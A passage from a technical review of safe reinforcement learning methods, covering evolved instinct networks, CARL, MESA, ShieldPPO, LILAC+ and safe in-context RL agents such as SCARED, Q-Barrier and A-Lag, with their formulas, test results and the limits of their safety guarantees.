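| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random starting policy with instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Random starting policy alone | 75.9 | −13.3 |

Agents that evolved without an instinct avoided the zones just as well but often failed to reach the goal, so the instinct's main benefit was that it let the agent do its task while staying safe. The instinct also depended on the policy more than the design suggests. When paired with a random policy, it prevented only a little over half of the violations, probably because it had evolved alongside one particular policy. The tests used the same zones and four goals as training, so they don't show how the agent would behave somewhere new.

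A later version can work with an unfamiliar policy. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, let the instinct see the action that the policy proposes. They first trained a policy to reach a goal in a simulator without hazards. They then froze it, added 24 hazard zones and trained the instinct with the reward

$$r_{\text{instinct}} = (1 - 100h)\,m\,r_{\text{goal}} \times 15$$

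Here $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $m$ is the share of control left to the policy, and $r_{\text{goal}}$ is positive when the agent gets closer to the goal. The instinct's reward is highest when it leaves the policy alone in safe conditions, and it is heavily penalized if the policy enters a hazard on its way to the goal. As written, the formula also rewards a step inside a hazard that moves *away* from the goal, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Such steps should be uncommon if the policy is good at approaching the goal.

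They then attached the trained instinct to a new policy that had to learn a different task. The agent had significantly fewer violations than an ordinary RL agent and performed about as well. The hazards could be in new places, but they had to look the same to the agent's sensors.

### Predicting disasters before acting

Hazards that look the same can require different behaviour. For example, a wide car hits the edge of the road on a turn that is safe for a narrow one. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) addressed this with CARL, an agent that learns a model of what its actions do and uses it to plan.

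In simulation, CARL practises with cars of many widths without being told the width. It trains several networks, usually five, to predict the next state and whether that state is catastrophic. Catastrophes do no real harm at this stage and provide the examples the networks need. When the agent meets a new car, it compares many possible sequences of actions $A$ using the score

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{H} p_i(A)$$

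where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward, $p_i(A)$ is the estimated probability of catastrophe at step $i$, $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead, and $\lambda$ is a large penalty. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. It also updates its model with what happens, so its predictions become more accurate as it gets used to the car.

Zhang and colleagues compared CARL with the same planner without the penalty, a version of MAML, and an agent trained against an adversary that disturbed its movements. The table shows the hardest version of each test.

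| Test | Training range | Hardest test | Result for CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turning a corner | Width 0.05–0.1 | 0.2 | Only method to complete the turn; others hit the road edge in nearly every episode |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Length 0.4–0.8 | 2.5 | Failed in nearly every episode, but later than the others |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | Other joints disabled | Front foot disabled | Return about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the best alternatives; fewest falls onto its head |
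| Two balls turned in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026–0.027 | 0.029 | Higher return and fewer drops than the planner without the penalty |

On familiar cars and poles, caution slightly lowered the return, but CARL's return improved relative to the other methods as the new task differed more from the training tasks. With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly every method failed in every episode. CARL earned more reward because it kept the pole up for longer, but the extra time would matter little if dropping the pole were fatal.

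Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that needs no catastrophe labels and instead judges each plan by the worse half of its predicted returns. In these tests, low predicted reward was a poor substitute for a direct signal of danger. This version earned only about 750 on the half-cheetah, and in the robot hand it dropped the balls more often than the planner without any caution.

In CARL, $p_i$ is the share of networks that put the probability of catastrophe above a threshold, normally 50 percent, according to an appendix to *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020). If all five networks gave 40 percent, the penalty would be zero. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent made the car perform worse. The car often refused to turn and sometimes hit other parts of the road edge that it had never encountered in training.

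### Adapting the estimate of danger

In MESA, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) used meta-learning for the estimate of danger instead of the policy. Their *safety critic* estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation, giving less weight to violations further ahead:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\, C(s_t)\right]$$

where $C$ is 1 in a state that breaks the safety rule and 0 otherwise. While $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is below a chosen limit, the task policy acts. Above the limit, a recovery policy takes over and tries to lower the risk.

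The critic learns from stored records of safe and unsafe behaviour in several environments. MAML finds starting weights from which the critic can adapt quickly, and training on a small set of records from the new environment then adjusts them. The agent then learns its task while continuing to update the critic. The safety rule stays the same across environments, but the movements that lead to a violation can change. For instance, a robot's head must never hit the ground, but which movements make the robot fall depends on which joint has failed.

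In five simulated tasks, MESA had up to 50% fewer violations than earlier methods, with similar task performance. It helped most with the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant" whose joints had lost power. In two navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the records together, without meta-learning, did nearly as well as MESA, probably because safe behaviour hardly changed between environments. CARL did best in one of the navigation tasks. With the two walking robots, it mostly avoided violations by making little progress, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its planner.

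With the usual settings, a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ of 0.8 and a limit of 0.1, the critic can also miss a disaster that is certain but distant. A violation 11 steps ahead scores $0.8^{11}$, or about 0.086, which is below the limit, so the task policy keeps control. This is harmless if the agent can still avoid the disaster later, but not if it has already made the fatal decision, as can happen with a jump in CoinRun.

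The records from the new environment are a bigger problem. A policy acting at random collected them, and they include many violations.

| Task | Steps recorded in the new environment | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | about 200 | 36 |
| Pole on a cart | 1,000 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The reported reduction in violations covers only those after this stage. A quarter of the half-cheetah records were enough for good results, while performance fell with an eighth, but even a quarter would mean about 600 violations. Luo and colleagues suggest using accident logs from earlier robots. This makes sense if those robots worked under the same conditions, but in that case the environment is not entirely new.

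### Remembering mistakes and tightening limits

ShieldPPO, from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), uses past accidents more simply. It stores each catastrophic action in a table, together with the state in which the agent took it, and the agent can never choose that action in that state again. The agent starts without knowing which actions are catastrophic, but the table carries over to new tasks and other agents can use it too.

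The test environment is a grid where some squares occasionally contain lava. The agent can't see the lava, only a code for the current layout, so learning about one layout doesn't help with another. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and stepping on lava loses 1,000. ShieldPPO was the only method to settle reliably on the best route. An ordinary RL agent usually learned to stay put, as did an agent trained to avoid bad outcomes. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

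With the shield, the agent never repeated a mistake, but it has to make each mistake once. The grid has about $2 \times 10^{25}$ possible lava layouts, so no table could cover them all, although in practice agents rarely encounter most of them. The method also needs a manageable number of distinct states and someone who can tell the agent which action caused the accident.

A safety component can also become stricter when conditions get worse. In LILAC+, Tomashevskiy (2026) does this for a simulated car joining a busy motorway. The component tracks how dense the traffic is, how aggressively others drive and how noisy the sensors are, and predicts how these will change. In riskier conditions it requires larger gaps between cars. It also divides the remaining budget for harm $B$ over the remaining $N$ steps, giving a limit for each step of roughly

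$$\tau = \frac{B}{N} \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha R + \beta \max(0, \rho - 1)}$$

where $R$ is the predicted risk, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are adjustable weights. The ratio $\rho$ compares how fast conditions are changing with how fast the agent has recently managed to adapt. Suppose 10 units of budget remain for 20 steps and both weights are 1. The limit is 0.5 when predicted risk is zero and the agent can keep up. If $R = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, it falls to about 0.17. The component replaces any action that would exceed the limit.

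| Method | Steps with a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97 percent of the violations. Adaptive limits removed about two thirds of the rest and lowered the reward by a further 8 percent. But the component read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. On a real road it would have to infer them, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the limits could be wrong if it inferred or predicted the conditions badly. The results also come from a single driving task.

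Other recent designs are meant to interfere less. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) adds a small risk predictor to a frozen model of the world. The agent follows its plan unchanged if the plan looks safe. Otherwise, the system searches for the closest plan that does. This raised the rate of safe arrival by 13 to 42 percentage points in navigation and jointed-robot tasks, but by only 2 and 4 points in difficult cases of two object-handling tasks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) reports a test on real hardware in which the agent started from a policy prepared beforehand, roughly doubled that policy's reward, and met its safety constraint throughout learning.

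### How similar do the dangers have to be?

All of these components assume that something about danger carries over to the new task.

| Design | What marks danger in training | What must stay the same | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instinct | A penalty | Which places are dangerous | The goal |
| Transferable instinct | A cost for entering a hazard | How hazards look to the sensors | The task and the layout |
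| CARL | A label on each state | The kinds of catastrophe | Body size, ball size or a failed joint |
| MESA | A label on each state | The safety rule | How the robot moves |
| ShieldPPO | A label on the mistaken action | Which actions are catastrophic in each state | The lava layout and sometimes the goal |
| LILAC+ | A cost and known traffic conditions | The basic safety goals | Traffic and sensor noise |

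Most of these tests involve what the first section called shifted dangers, which are familiar in kind but differ in place or strength. CARL's results show that even a shifted danger can be too far from training. Its car performed acceptably at twice the greatest training width, but its pole fell in nearly every episode at just under twice the greatest training length. Luo and colleagues trained MESA on joints that had lost all their power, then tested it on joints that had lost only part of it. MESA again had fewer violations than the critic trained without meta-learning. But this change may have been easier than it sounds, because a weak joint is between a healthy one and a dead one.

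None of the designs would recognise the electrified floor tile from the first section. An instinct has no sensor for it, and CARL's networks would probably all predict an ordinary step. ShieldPPO would learn about the tile only from an agent that had stepped on it.

One response is to treat unfamiliarity as a danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that intervenes if an action's predicted safety is too low or the system's uncertainty about the result is too high. Like the ensemble alarms described earlier, this works only when the networks' predictions about a danger differ. A very sensitive filter may also block harmless actions, as the blocker of Kenton and colleagues seemed to do.

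### What does one missed danger cost?

A safety component can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Suppose the inspection in the ten-step example with $C = 5{,}000$ is sometimes wrong. After a false alarm, the agent takes nine safe actions instead of nine risky ones and loses 9 points. After a miss, it ends with −5,000 instead of 9, a loss of 5,009. One miss therefore loses as many points as about 557 false alarms.

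Even so, an agent that maximises its average return will put up with many misses. If the inspection misses a fraction $m$ of traps and raises no false alarms, it is still better than gambling blindly as long as

$$17.99 - 5.01\,m > 14.98$$

which holds for any $m$ below about 60 percent. Over 10,000 trials, about ten would have traps, and an agent with an inspection that poor would fall into six of them.

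If the first error is fatal, the agent's chance of surviving also depends on how many dangers it faces while exploring. If each danger is missed independently with probability $m$, the agent survives $n$ dangers with probability $(1-m)^n$.

| Share of dangers missed | 10 dangerous moments | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
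| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A component that catches 99 percent of dangers would be a great success by the standards of these experiments. An agent with this component that faced 100 dangers would collide once on average, well within a budget of 25 collisions. If each collision were fatal, the same agent would have a 37 percent chance of surviving.

If any violation were fatal, the evolved agent with an instinct, which averaged 0.05 violations, would have met disaster in up to one run in 20. LILAC+ with adaptive limits averaged 1.55 violations, which would leave only about a fifth of runs unharmed if the violations were also independent. More runs would escape if the violations were clustered in fewer runs, but a violation in LILAC+ isn't necessarily a crash.

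A safety component's misses are often correlated. It may catch every ordinary pit and miss every smooth-edged one. In a room without smooth-edged pits, the robot is safer than the table suggests, but it will fall into the first one on its route. CARL or MESA can learn from the fall if the robot can climb out; otherwise, its component can't learn from it. Sharing records across a fleet, as in ShieldPPO, could still protect the other robots if someone works out what happened and the next pit is similar enough for the record to apply.

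## Can an agent that adapts only through its memory keep within a safety budget?

Safe in-context reinforcement learning depends on an agent remembering harmful events it survives, such as where a robot had a collision. The agent's weights stay fixed, and its memory holds the rewards and costs of the trial so far. It has to use that record to earn more reward and do less harm from one episode to the next.

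Moeini and colleagues describe their work, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, as the first study of this problem. They use the constrained problem from the first section, in which the budget $\delta$ limits the expected cost of each episode separately. They also want the agent to adjust to the budget without retraining, earning more reward when the user tolerates more harm and acting more carefully when the user tolerates less.

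### Training with a price on harm

The method, SCARED, trains a transformer by reinforcement learning over many tasks, much as RL² trains a recurrent network. The transformer reads the history of states, actions, rewards and costs, together with the *cost-to-go*, which is the budget left in the current episode. If the budget is 5 and the robot hits an obstacle, the cost-to-go falls to 4, then returns to 5 when the next episode begins. Each training trial uses a random task and a random budget, so the agent practises with both generous and tight limits.

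Safe RL usually enforces a budget with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on harm that training adjusts. With one limit per episode, the standard method has one price per episode:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right] - \sum_{k=1}^{H} \lambda_k\left(\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\right)$$

Training raises $\lambda_k$ when episode $k$ goes over budget and lowers it when the episode is under. Moeini and colleagues found this method unsuitable because it fixes the number of episodes before training begins. If some trials are shorter, the $\lambda_k$ for late episodes get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. A longer trial would include episodes that have no $\lambda_k$ at all.

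Using one price for the total cost creates another problem. Suppose the budget is 5 and three episodes have expected costs of 8, 5 and 2. The first is 3 over and the third is 3 under, so the total shows no overspending. SCARED therefore counts only the overruns:

$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} G(\tau_k)\right] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\right)$$

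In the example the penalty is $3\lambda$, and making the third episode even safer would not reduce it. The price then changes according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta \max_k\left(\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta\right)\right)$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.3. It falls only if every episode is under budget.

Optimisation researchers call this an *exact penalty*, because a large enough penalty makes the best policy obey the limit exactly. Suppose each extra unit of expected cost lets the agent earn 0.2 more reward. If the penalty is 0.1 for each unit over the limit, the agent still gains by exceeding the budget. With any penalty above 0.2, such as 0.3, the agent does best by using its whole budget and no more. If the penalty applied to every unit of cost, a penalty of 0.3 would make the agent avoid all cost, and only a penalty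 of exactly 0.2 would make it willing to stop at the limit.

The exact penalty is therefore easier to tune, but it gives the agent no reason to do less harm than the budget allows. If collisions save time, a well-trained agent will use up its collision budget.

### What the theorem covers

This process settles when the policy is the best one for the current penalty weight and the update leaves that weight unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy then meets the limit in every episode and earns as much reward as any policy that does. They also prove the converse, that for every optimal policy there is a penalty weight at which the process would settle on it.

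The first half has a short proof. If any episode were over budget, the penalty weight would rise, so if the weight is stable, no episode is over budget. The policy therefore incurs no penalty, and neither does any other policy that keeps to the limits. Since it has the highest score, none of those policies can get more reward. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy within the limits exists. The second half also assumes that the original version, with one penalty weight per episode, has a solution that matches the constrained problem.

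Moeini and colleagues do not prove that training ever reaches such a point. The theorem also covers only the single task the agent trains on, so it gives no guarantee for a new one.

SCARED's program also differs from the formula in that it can't compute expected costs exactly, so it penalises recorded episodes whose actual cost exceeded the budget. This probably makes it stricter. In Tetteh and Fleming's example from the first section, one episode in ten goes far over budget while the average stays within it. The program would penalise those bad episodes, although the formula would impose no penalty.

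### The five tests

The tests that Moeini and colleagues designed have become the standard ones for this problem.

| Test | What the agent can't sense | What incurs a cost | What changes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom, a 9 × 9 grid | The goal and 25 obstacles | Stepping on an obstacle | Goals and obstacles move from the centre towards the edges |
| SafeDarkMujoco, with a simulated point robot and a car | The goal and the obstacles | Hitting an obstacle | The same |
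| SafeVelocity, with a half-cheetah and an ant | The speed limit | Running above the limit | New limits from the same range |

The point robot and car tasks are continuous versions of the dark room. Each robot senses its own position and movement but has no working range sensor to detect its surroundings.

In the grid, the agent starts at the centre and has 30 steps to find the goal. A trial lasts 50 episodes. A corner square is about a seventeenth as likely as the centre to be drawn for an obstacle in training, and about 17 times as likely in testing. The goals also move outwards in testing, so an agent that searches only near the centre will usually fail.

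Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Two of them update their weights on the new task: MAML with a penalty for cost, and SafeMeta, whose update rule is designed to respect the constraint. The third, *safe algorithm distillation* (Safe AD), applies the algorithm distillation described earlier to the learning histories of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard safe-RL algorithm. Its transformer also receives the reward and the cost still to come in the episode. These are unknown in a new task, so the user sets them as targets.

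### What SCARED achieved

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the course of a trial in all five tests. Safe AD did the same in the grid, but more slowly. Its return also rose with the point robot and the car, but its cost did not fall, and with the ant its cost rose while its return fell. MAML failed to combine safety with good performance in any test. SafeMeta achieved high returns in the speed tests but did not reduce its violations.

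SCARED also achieved higher returns with larger budgets, and the highest episode cost in a trial usually stayed near or below the limit. Safe AD's return in the grid fell as its budget grew, and the two weight-updating methods behaved much the same at every budget.

In the grid, SCARED achieved these results with less data and a smaller network than Safe AD. It used about 1 million steps of experience and about 6 million parameters, while Safe AD used about 4 million steps, including those needed to record the learning histories, and about 25 million parameters.

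Memory length may explain part of the difference. SCARED kept 1,500 steps, enough for a whole trial in the grid, and did worse with a shorter memory. Safe AD worked best with a short memory, and its main version kept only 100 steps, or a little over three full-length episodes. An obstacle it hit in the first episode could therefore drop out of its memory long before the trial ended.

In the grid, Moeini and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive form of distillation, which replaces real learning histories with one good policy's actions plus random noise. It failed on the new rooms because random mistakes contain no examples of how to learn from a collision.

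The comparison with MAML and SafeMeta is less informative because it does not isolate the effect of memory. Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating weights is not enough to control cost without a memory that lasts across episodes. But those two methods used networks of about 205,000 parameters, far smaller than SCARED's, and were also trained differently.

### Checking each action against the remaining budget

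SCARED receives the remaining budget as an input, but nothing checks whether its next action would stay within that budget. In an unfamiliar room, the fixed policy may still favour an action that is likely to exceed it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, May 2026) adds such a check to a SCARED agent.

Their system, Q-Barrier, has four networks that estimate how much cost will follow an action before the episode ends. It uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat{Q}_C(a)$, and subtracts it from the remaining budget $B_t$ to get a margin:

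$$b(a) = B_t - \hat{Q}_C(a)$$

If the margin is negative, the system makes the action less likely by giving it the weight

$$w(a) = \pi(a)\,e^{-\max(0,\,-b(a))}$$

Suppose the budget has 2 units left. The policy gives a 70 percent chance to a short cut with a predicted cost of 4 and a 30 percent chance to a detour with a predicted cost of 1. The detour keeps its weight of 0.3. The short cut's weight falls to $0.7 \times e^{-2}$, or about 0.095, so its probability drops to 24 percent. A stricter version removes the short cut. Kwon and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly in most tests, and used the softer one because small errors in the estimates can cause problems with a strict cut-off.

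The tested version is more lenient than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the test, before comparing it with the predicted cost. In the grid, an agent with 4 units left can choose an action with a predicted cost of 5 without any reduction in its weight.

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the margin can shrink. If $b_{t+1}$ is the margin of the safest action available at the next step, then

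$$b_{t+1} \ge b_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the cost estimate was too low, compared with the cost just incurred and the system's own prediction of what will follow. The error in predicting the next situation is at most $\varepsilon$, and $L$ measures how sharply the cost estimate changes from one situation to another. If both errors were zero, an action within the budget would always lead to a situation where another action within the budget was available.

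In practice the errors can add up over an episode, and the proof does not guarantee that they stay small. A related check on the cost estimates failed on about 28 percent of steps in the grid. Even with perfect estimates, the softer version can still choose an action that does not fit the budget. Kwon and colleagues say that the theorem does not certify the agent's safety in use.

Q-Barrier also relaxes the constraint. SCARED has to keep the expected cost of every episode within the budget, but Q-Barrier's limit applies to the average over the trial. The first episode can therefore exceed the limit if later ones bring the average back within it.

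The table compares SCARED with and without Q-Barrier, averaged over 100 test tasks with different budgets.

| Test | Return | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 → 0.90 | 1.66 → 0.87 |
| Ant | 247.8 → 324.4 | 1.34 → 0.34 |
| Half-cheetah | 252.8 → 154.3 | 1.84 → 0.35 |
| Point robot | Higher early in the trial | 4.00 → 2.99, from episode 3 on |
| Car | Higher early in the trial | 2.95 → 2.37, from episode 2 on |

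In both the grid and ant environments, the agent with Q-Barrier earned more reward and did less harm than SCARED. SCARED was too cautious with small budgets. With a budget near 1 in the grid, it earned less than 10 over a 50-episode trial, while the agent with Q-Barrier earned more than 40 and stayed within the limit. The agent with Q-Barrier exceeded its limit mostly when the budget was close to zero, where even a small error in the cost estimate matters.

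The results for the point robot and the car are less reassuring. Q-Barrier raised the cost at the start of the trial, when an agent facing serious hazards most needs protection because it knows least about the task. Kwon and colleagues found that, averaged over whole trials and a range of budgets, Q-Barrier lowered the cost by only 2.1 percent for the point robot and 1.0 percent for the car.

With the half-cheetah, the large fall in cost came with a 39 percent fall in return. Q-Barrier's predictions were least accurate there. The system chooses among eight actions drawn from the policy. In about a fifth of decisions, none of the eight fitted the budget, and drawing 16 did not help.

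In the grid, Q-Barrier needed both its check on actions and its extra training to get the full gain. The extra training teaches the network to predict what will happen next, which gives it a better internal description of the task. Without the check, the agent earned 0.81 at a cost of 2.00. Without the extra training, it earned 0.77 at a cost of 1.75. With both, it earned 0.90 at a cost of 0.92. Better predictions alone made the agent more successful without making it safer than SCARED.

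### When a trial outlasts training

An agent with fixed weights can still lose its safe behaviour if a trial runs longer than the training trials, even though it cannot forget a danger through further training. Kwon and colleagues tested this with Q-Barrier agents whose memory always held the latest 1,500 steps.

| Agent | History covered in training | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
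| Grid | About 10 episodes | Episode 10: return 0.83, cost 1.15 | Episode 50: return 0.53, cost 4.66 |
| Grid | About 50 episodes | Episode 10: return 0.75, cost 2.38 | Episode 50: return 0.98, cost 0.62 |
| Point robot | About 20 episodes | Episode 20: return 0.64, cost 1.74 | Episode 100: return 0.34, cost 11.55 |
| Car | About 20 episodes | Episode 20: return 0.91, cost 1.45 | Episode 100: return 0.05, cost 2.34 |

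The point robot's cost rose more than sixfold although its weights did not change. A safety test of 20 episodes would have missed the whole increase. In the grid, the agent trained on shorter histories was safer than the other agent at episode 10 but far more dangerous at episode 50.

For the point robot and the car, the memory was not longer than in training, so its length alone can't explain the failure. Kwon and colleagues did not establish the cause, but one possibility is that the memory window no longer includes the start of the trial. The memory then contains a long record of practised behaviour without the exploration that led to it, which may never have happened in training.

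The car's cost was only 0.20 at episode 50, but its return was 0.04, so it had almost stopped reaching the goal, and the low cost did not mean it was driving carefully. Engineers could clear the memory every 20 episodes, but the agent would then have to find the obstacles again.

### A better teacher

Safe AD did badly in the original tests. In a later paper, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon and colleagues tried to improve it by changing what it imitates. The PPO-Lagrangian records show an algorithm gradually improving under a fixed safety budget, but contain no examples of how to search a new room without using much of the budget, or how to act differently when the budget is small.

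The researchers wrote a teacher program for each test to supply these examples. The teacher has the same information as the student, so it doesn't know where the goal and obstacles are. In the grid, it first searches for the goal. When it reaches a square with an untried move, it makes that move with probability

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{B}{B_{\max}}$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in training, here 15. With the full 15 units left, the teacher always tries the move. With 3 left, it does so 28 percent of the time and otherwise waits. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. Once it has found the goal, it takes the shortest route known to be free of obstacles. After two waits in a row it has to try something, so it goes on exploring even when its budget has run out.

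In the speed tests, the teacher increases its speed every 25 steps until it first incurs a cost. It then narrows down the limit and chooses a speed that fits the remaining budget.

Students whose teacher's budget varied earned nearly twice as much reward with the point robot and the car as students whose teacher always had the maximum budget. In the grid they also earned more, and their cost was about 0.8 lower per episode. Elsewhere the effect on cost was mixed.

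A student can also learn from its teacher to go over budget. Even with the best controllers, the teacher went over budget in 5 to 13 percent of episodes, depending on the test. A better teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. With the half-cheetah, the strong version of the teacher went over budget about half as often as the weak one. But Safe AD went over budget in 29.8 percent of episodes when it learned only from the strong version, compared with 10.5 percent when a quarter of its examples came from the weak one. Learning only from the strong version also gave Safe AD a much higher return, so it may have learned to run fast without learning precisely when to slow down.

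### Adjusting the price between episodes

The same paper introduces A-Lag, which adds a price on harm that changes while the agent is in use. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost of each action, $\hat{c}(a)$, and the agent chooses from adjusted probabilities:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat{c}(a)}$$

The price $\lambda$ starts at zero in each trial. After episode $k$ it becomes

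$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}}$$

but it can't fall below zero or rise above a maximum, $\lambda_{\max}$. In the grid, $\eta$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are both 1 and $B_{\max}$ is 15.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the first episode has a total cost of 9. The penalty per unit of predicted cost then rises to $(9 - 3)/15 = 0.4$. Suppose also that the original policy is equally likely to choose either of two moves, with predicted costs of 2 and 0 on the network's scale. The penalty multiplies the riskier move's weight by $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45, so its probability falls from 50 percent in the first episode to 31 percent.

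| Episode | Price during the episode | Chance of the riskier move | Cost of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 31% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 23% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 31% | – |

The agent gets no extra protection in the first episode, because the penalty rises only after it has exceeded its safety budget. A safe episode lowers the penalty. Even at the maximum penalty of 1, the agent would still have a 12 percent chance of choosing the riskier move, so A-Lag discourages harmful actions without ruling them out.

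The researchers chose $\lambda_{\max}$ by testing fixed penalty weights on training tasks and taking the highest one that kept the return above 75 percent of its value without a penalty. This rule sets a minimum return but doesn't limit the harm.

For a fixed history, a higher price provably never raises the expected *predicted* cost of the next action. The actual cost of an episode can still go up, because a different action leads to different situations later and the network predicts only the cost of the next step. Q-Barrier's networks instead estimate the cost of the rest of the episode.

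The table compares Safe AD with A-Lag, both trained on the new teacher's records. The return is the average over the last three episodes of a trial.

| Test | Return | Cost per episode | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.89 → 0.83 | 3.85 → 3.45 | 22.9% → 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.17 → 0.16 | 10.04 → 9.69 | 13.9% → 13.7% |
| Car | 0.49 → 0.46 | 14.77 → 11.80 | 20.7% → 16.4% |
| Half-cheetah | 206.7 → 218.5 | 3.70 → 3.59 | 12.3% → 15.8% |
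| Ant | 350.9 → 286.4 | 5.55 → 4.08 | 35.6% → 18.4% |

The average cost fell in all five tests, and the return fell in four. For the point robot and the half-cheetah, the difference in cost was small enough that the choice of test tasks could explain it.

Average cost also doesn't capture all of the harm. The half-cheetah's average cost fell slightly, but it went over budget more often. The ant went over budget about half as often, but when it did, the average excess was 12 instead of 6, so its total excess did not improve. The constrained decision transformer, an older method, went over budget in only 10.8 percent of episodes in the grid, fewer than either method in the table, but it almost never found the goal.

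To measure the effect of the penalty weight, the researchers ran the same A-Lag networks with the weight held at zero. The changing weight made violations less frequent in all five tests and lowered the average cost in four. In the ant test it raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08, so A-Lag's improvement over Safe AD there must have come from differences between training runs. In the grid, a fixed weight of 0.3 did almost as well as the changing one.

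A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depended on the training data. It had the lower average cost in 16 of 25 combinations of test and teacher quality. With the ant and only weak teachers, its cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD. A-Lag seems a useful adjustment for some agents, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on it for safety.

Kwon and colleagues did not compare A-Lag with SCARED or Q-Barrier, because those agents train by interacting with the tasks and A-Lag learns only from records. The numbers aren't comparable across the papers either, because the test setups differ. A-Lag's grid, for example, is 13 by 13 squares with 50 obstacles.

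### Finding hazards by hitting them

In the grid, point-robot and car tasks, all these agents find out where an obstacle is by hitting it. So does the hand-written teacher, whose planner for the point robot and the car steers around an obstacle only after the robot has incurred a cost there.

The average costs that Kwon and colleagues report for SafeDarkRoom imply about 83 collisions in a 50-episode trial for SCARED and about 44 for Q-Barrier. Q-Barrier's lower count is an improvement if collisions cause minor damage, but it makes no difference if the first collision destroys the robot.

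A better memory would not help before that first collision. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the grid, an agent that entered five new squares would avoid them all about 14 percent of the time. Experience from training can improve these odds when hazards tend to stay in the same places. In these tests it could worsen them, because the obstacles have moved to the edges and an agent trained on obstacles near the centre has reason to treat the edges as safer.

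A tighter budget doesn't solve the problem either. SCARED's training budgets in the grid never went below 1, so it never practised avoiding every collision. Even with a budget of zero, it would still have to choose between risking a collision and standing still, as described in the first section.

Mistakes are less serious in the speed tests. The agent can exceed the limit for a few steps at a small cost, learn roughly where the limit is, and then slow down. It could not learn this way if the machine broke as soon as it passed the limit.

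Ni and Kamgarpour set a stricter standard by requiring every policy the agent uses on the new task, including the first, to satisfy the constraint. The agent has no experience of the new task when it chooses its first policy, so it must have learned enough in training to choose a safe one.

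## What can be guaranteed about safety during adaptation?

A safety theorem may limit harm on average over many tasks, for each policy the agent uses on a task, or in every state the agent enters. Suppose a robot has a budget of 5 collisions per episode and works in ten rooms. If it averages 4 collisions per episode in nine rooms and 14 in the tenth, its average over all ten is 5, so it meets a limit on the average. A limit on each policy would rule out its behaviour in the tenth room but would still allow 5 collisions per episode. Only a limit on every state would rule out all collisions.

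### Averages over a series of tasks

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved limits on the average over tasks. Their agent meets tasks one after another and updates its weights on each with CRPO, an existing safe-RL algorithm. If the policy is within all its cost limits, CRPO raises the reward. Otherwise, it lowers one of the costs that are too high. After $M$ updates, the final policy's expected cost exceeds its limit by at most

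$$\frac{2}{\alpha M}\,D(\pi^*, \pi_0) + \frac{4\alpha\, c_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

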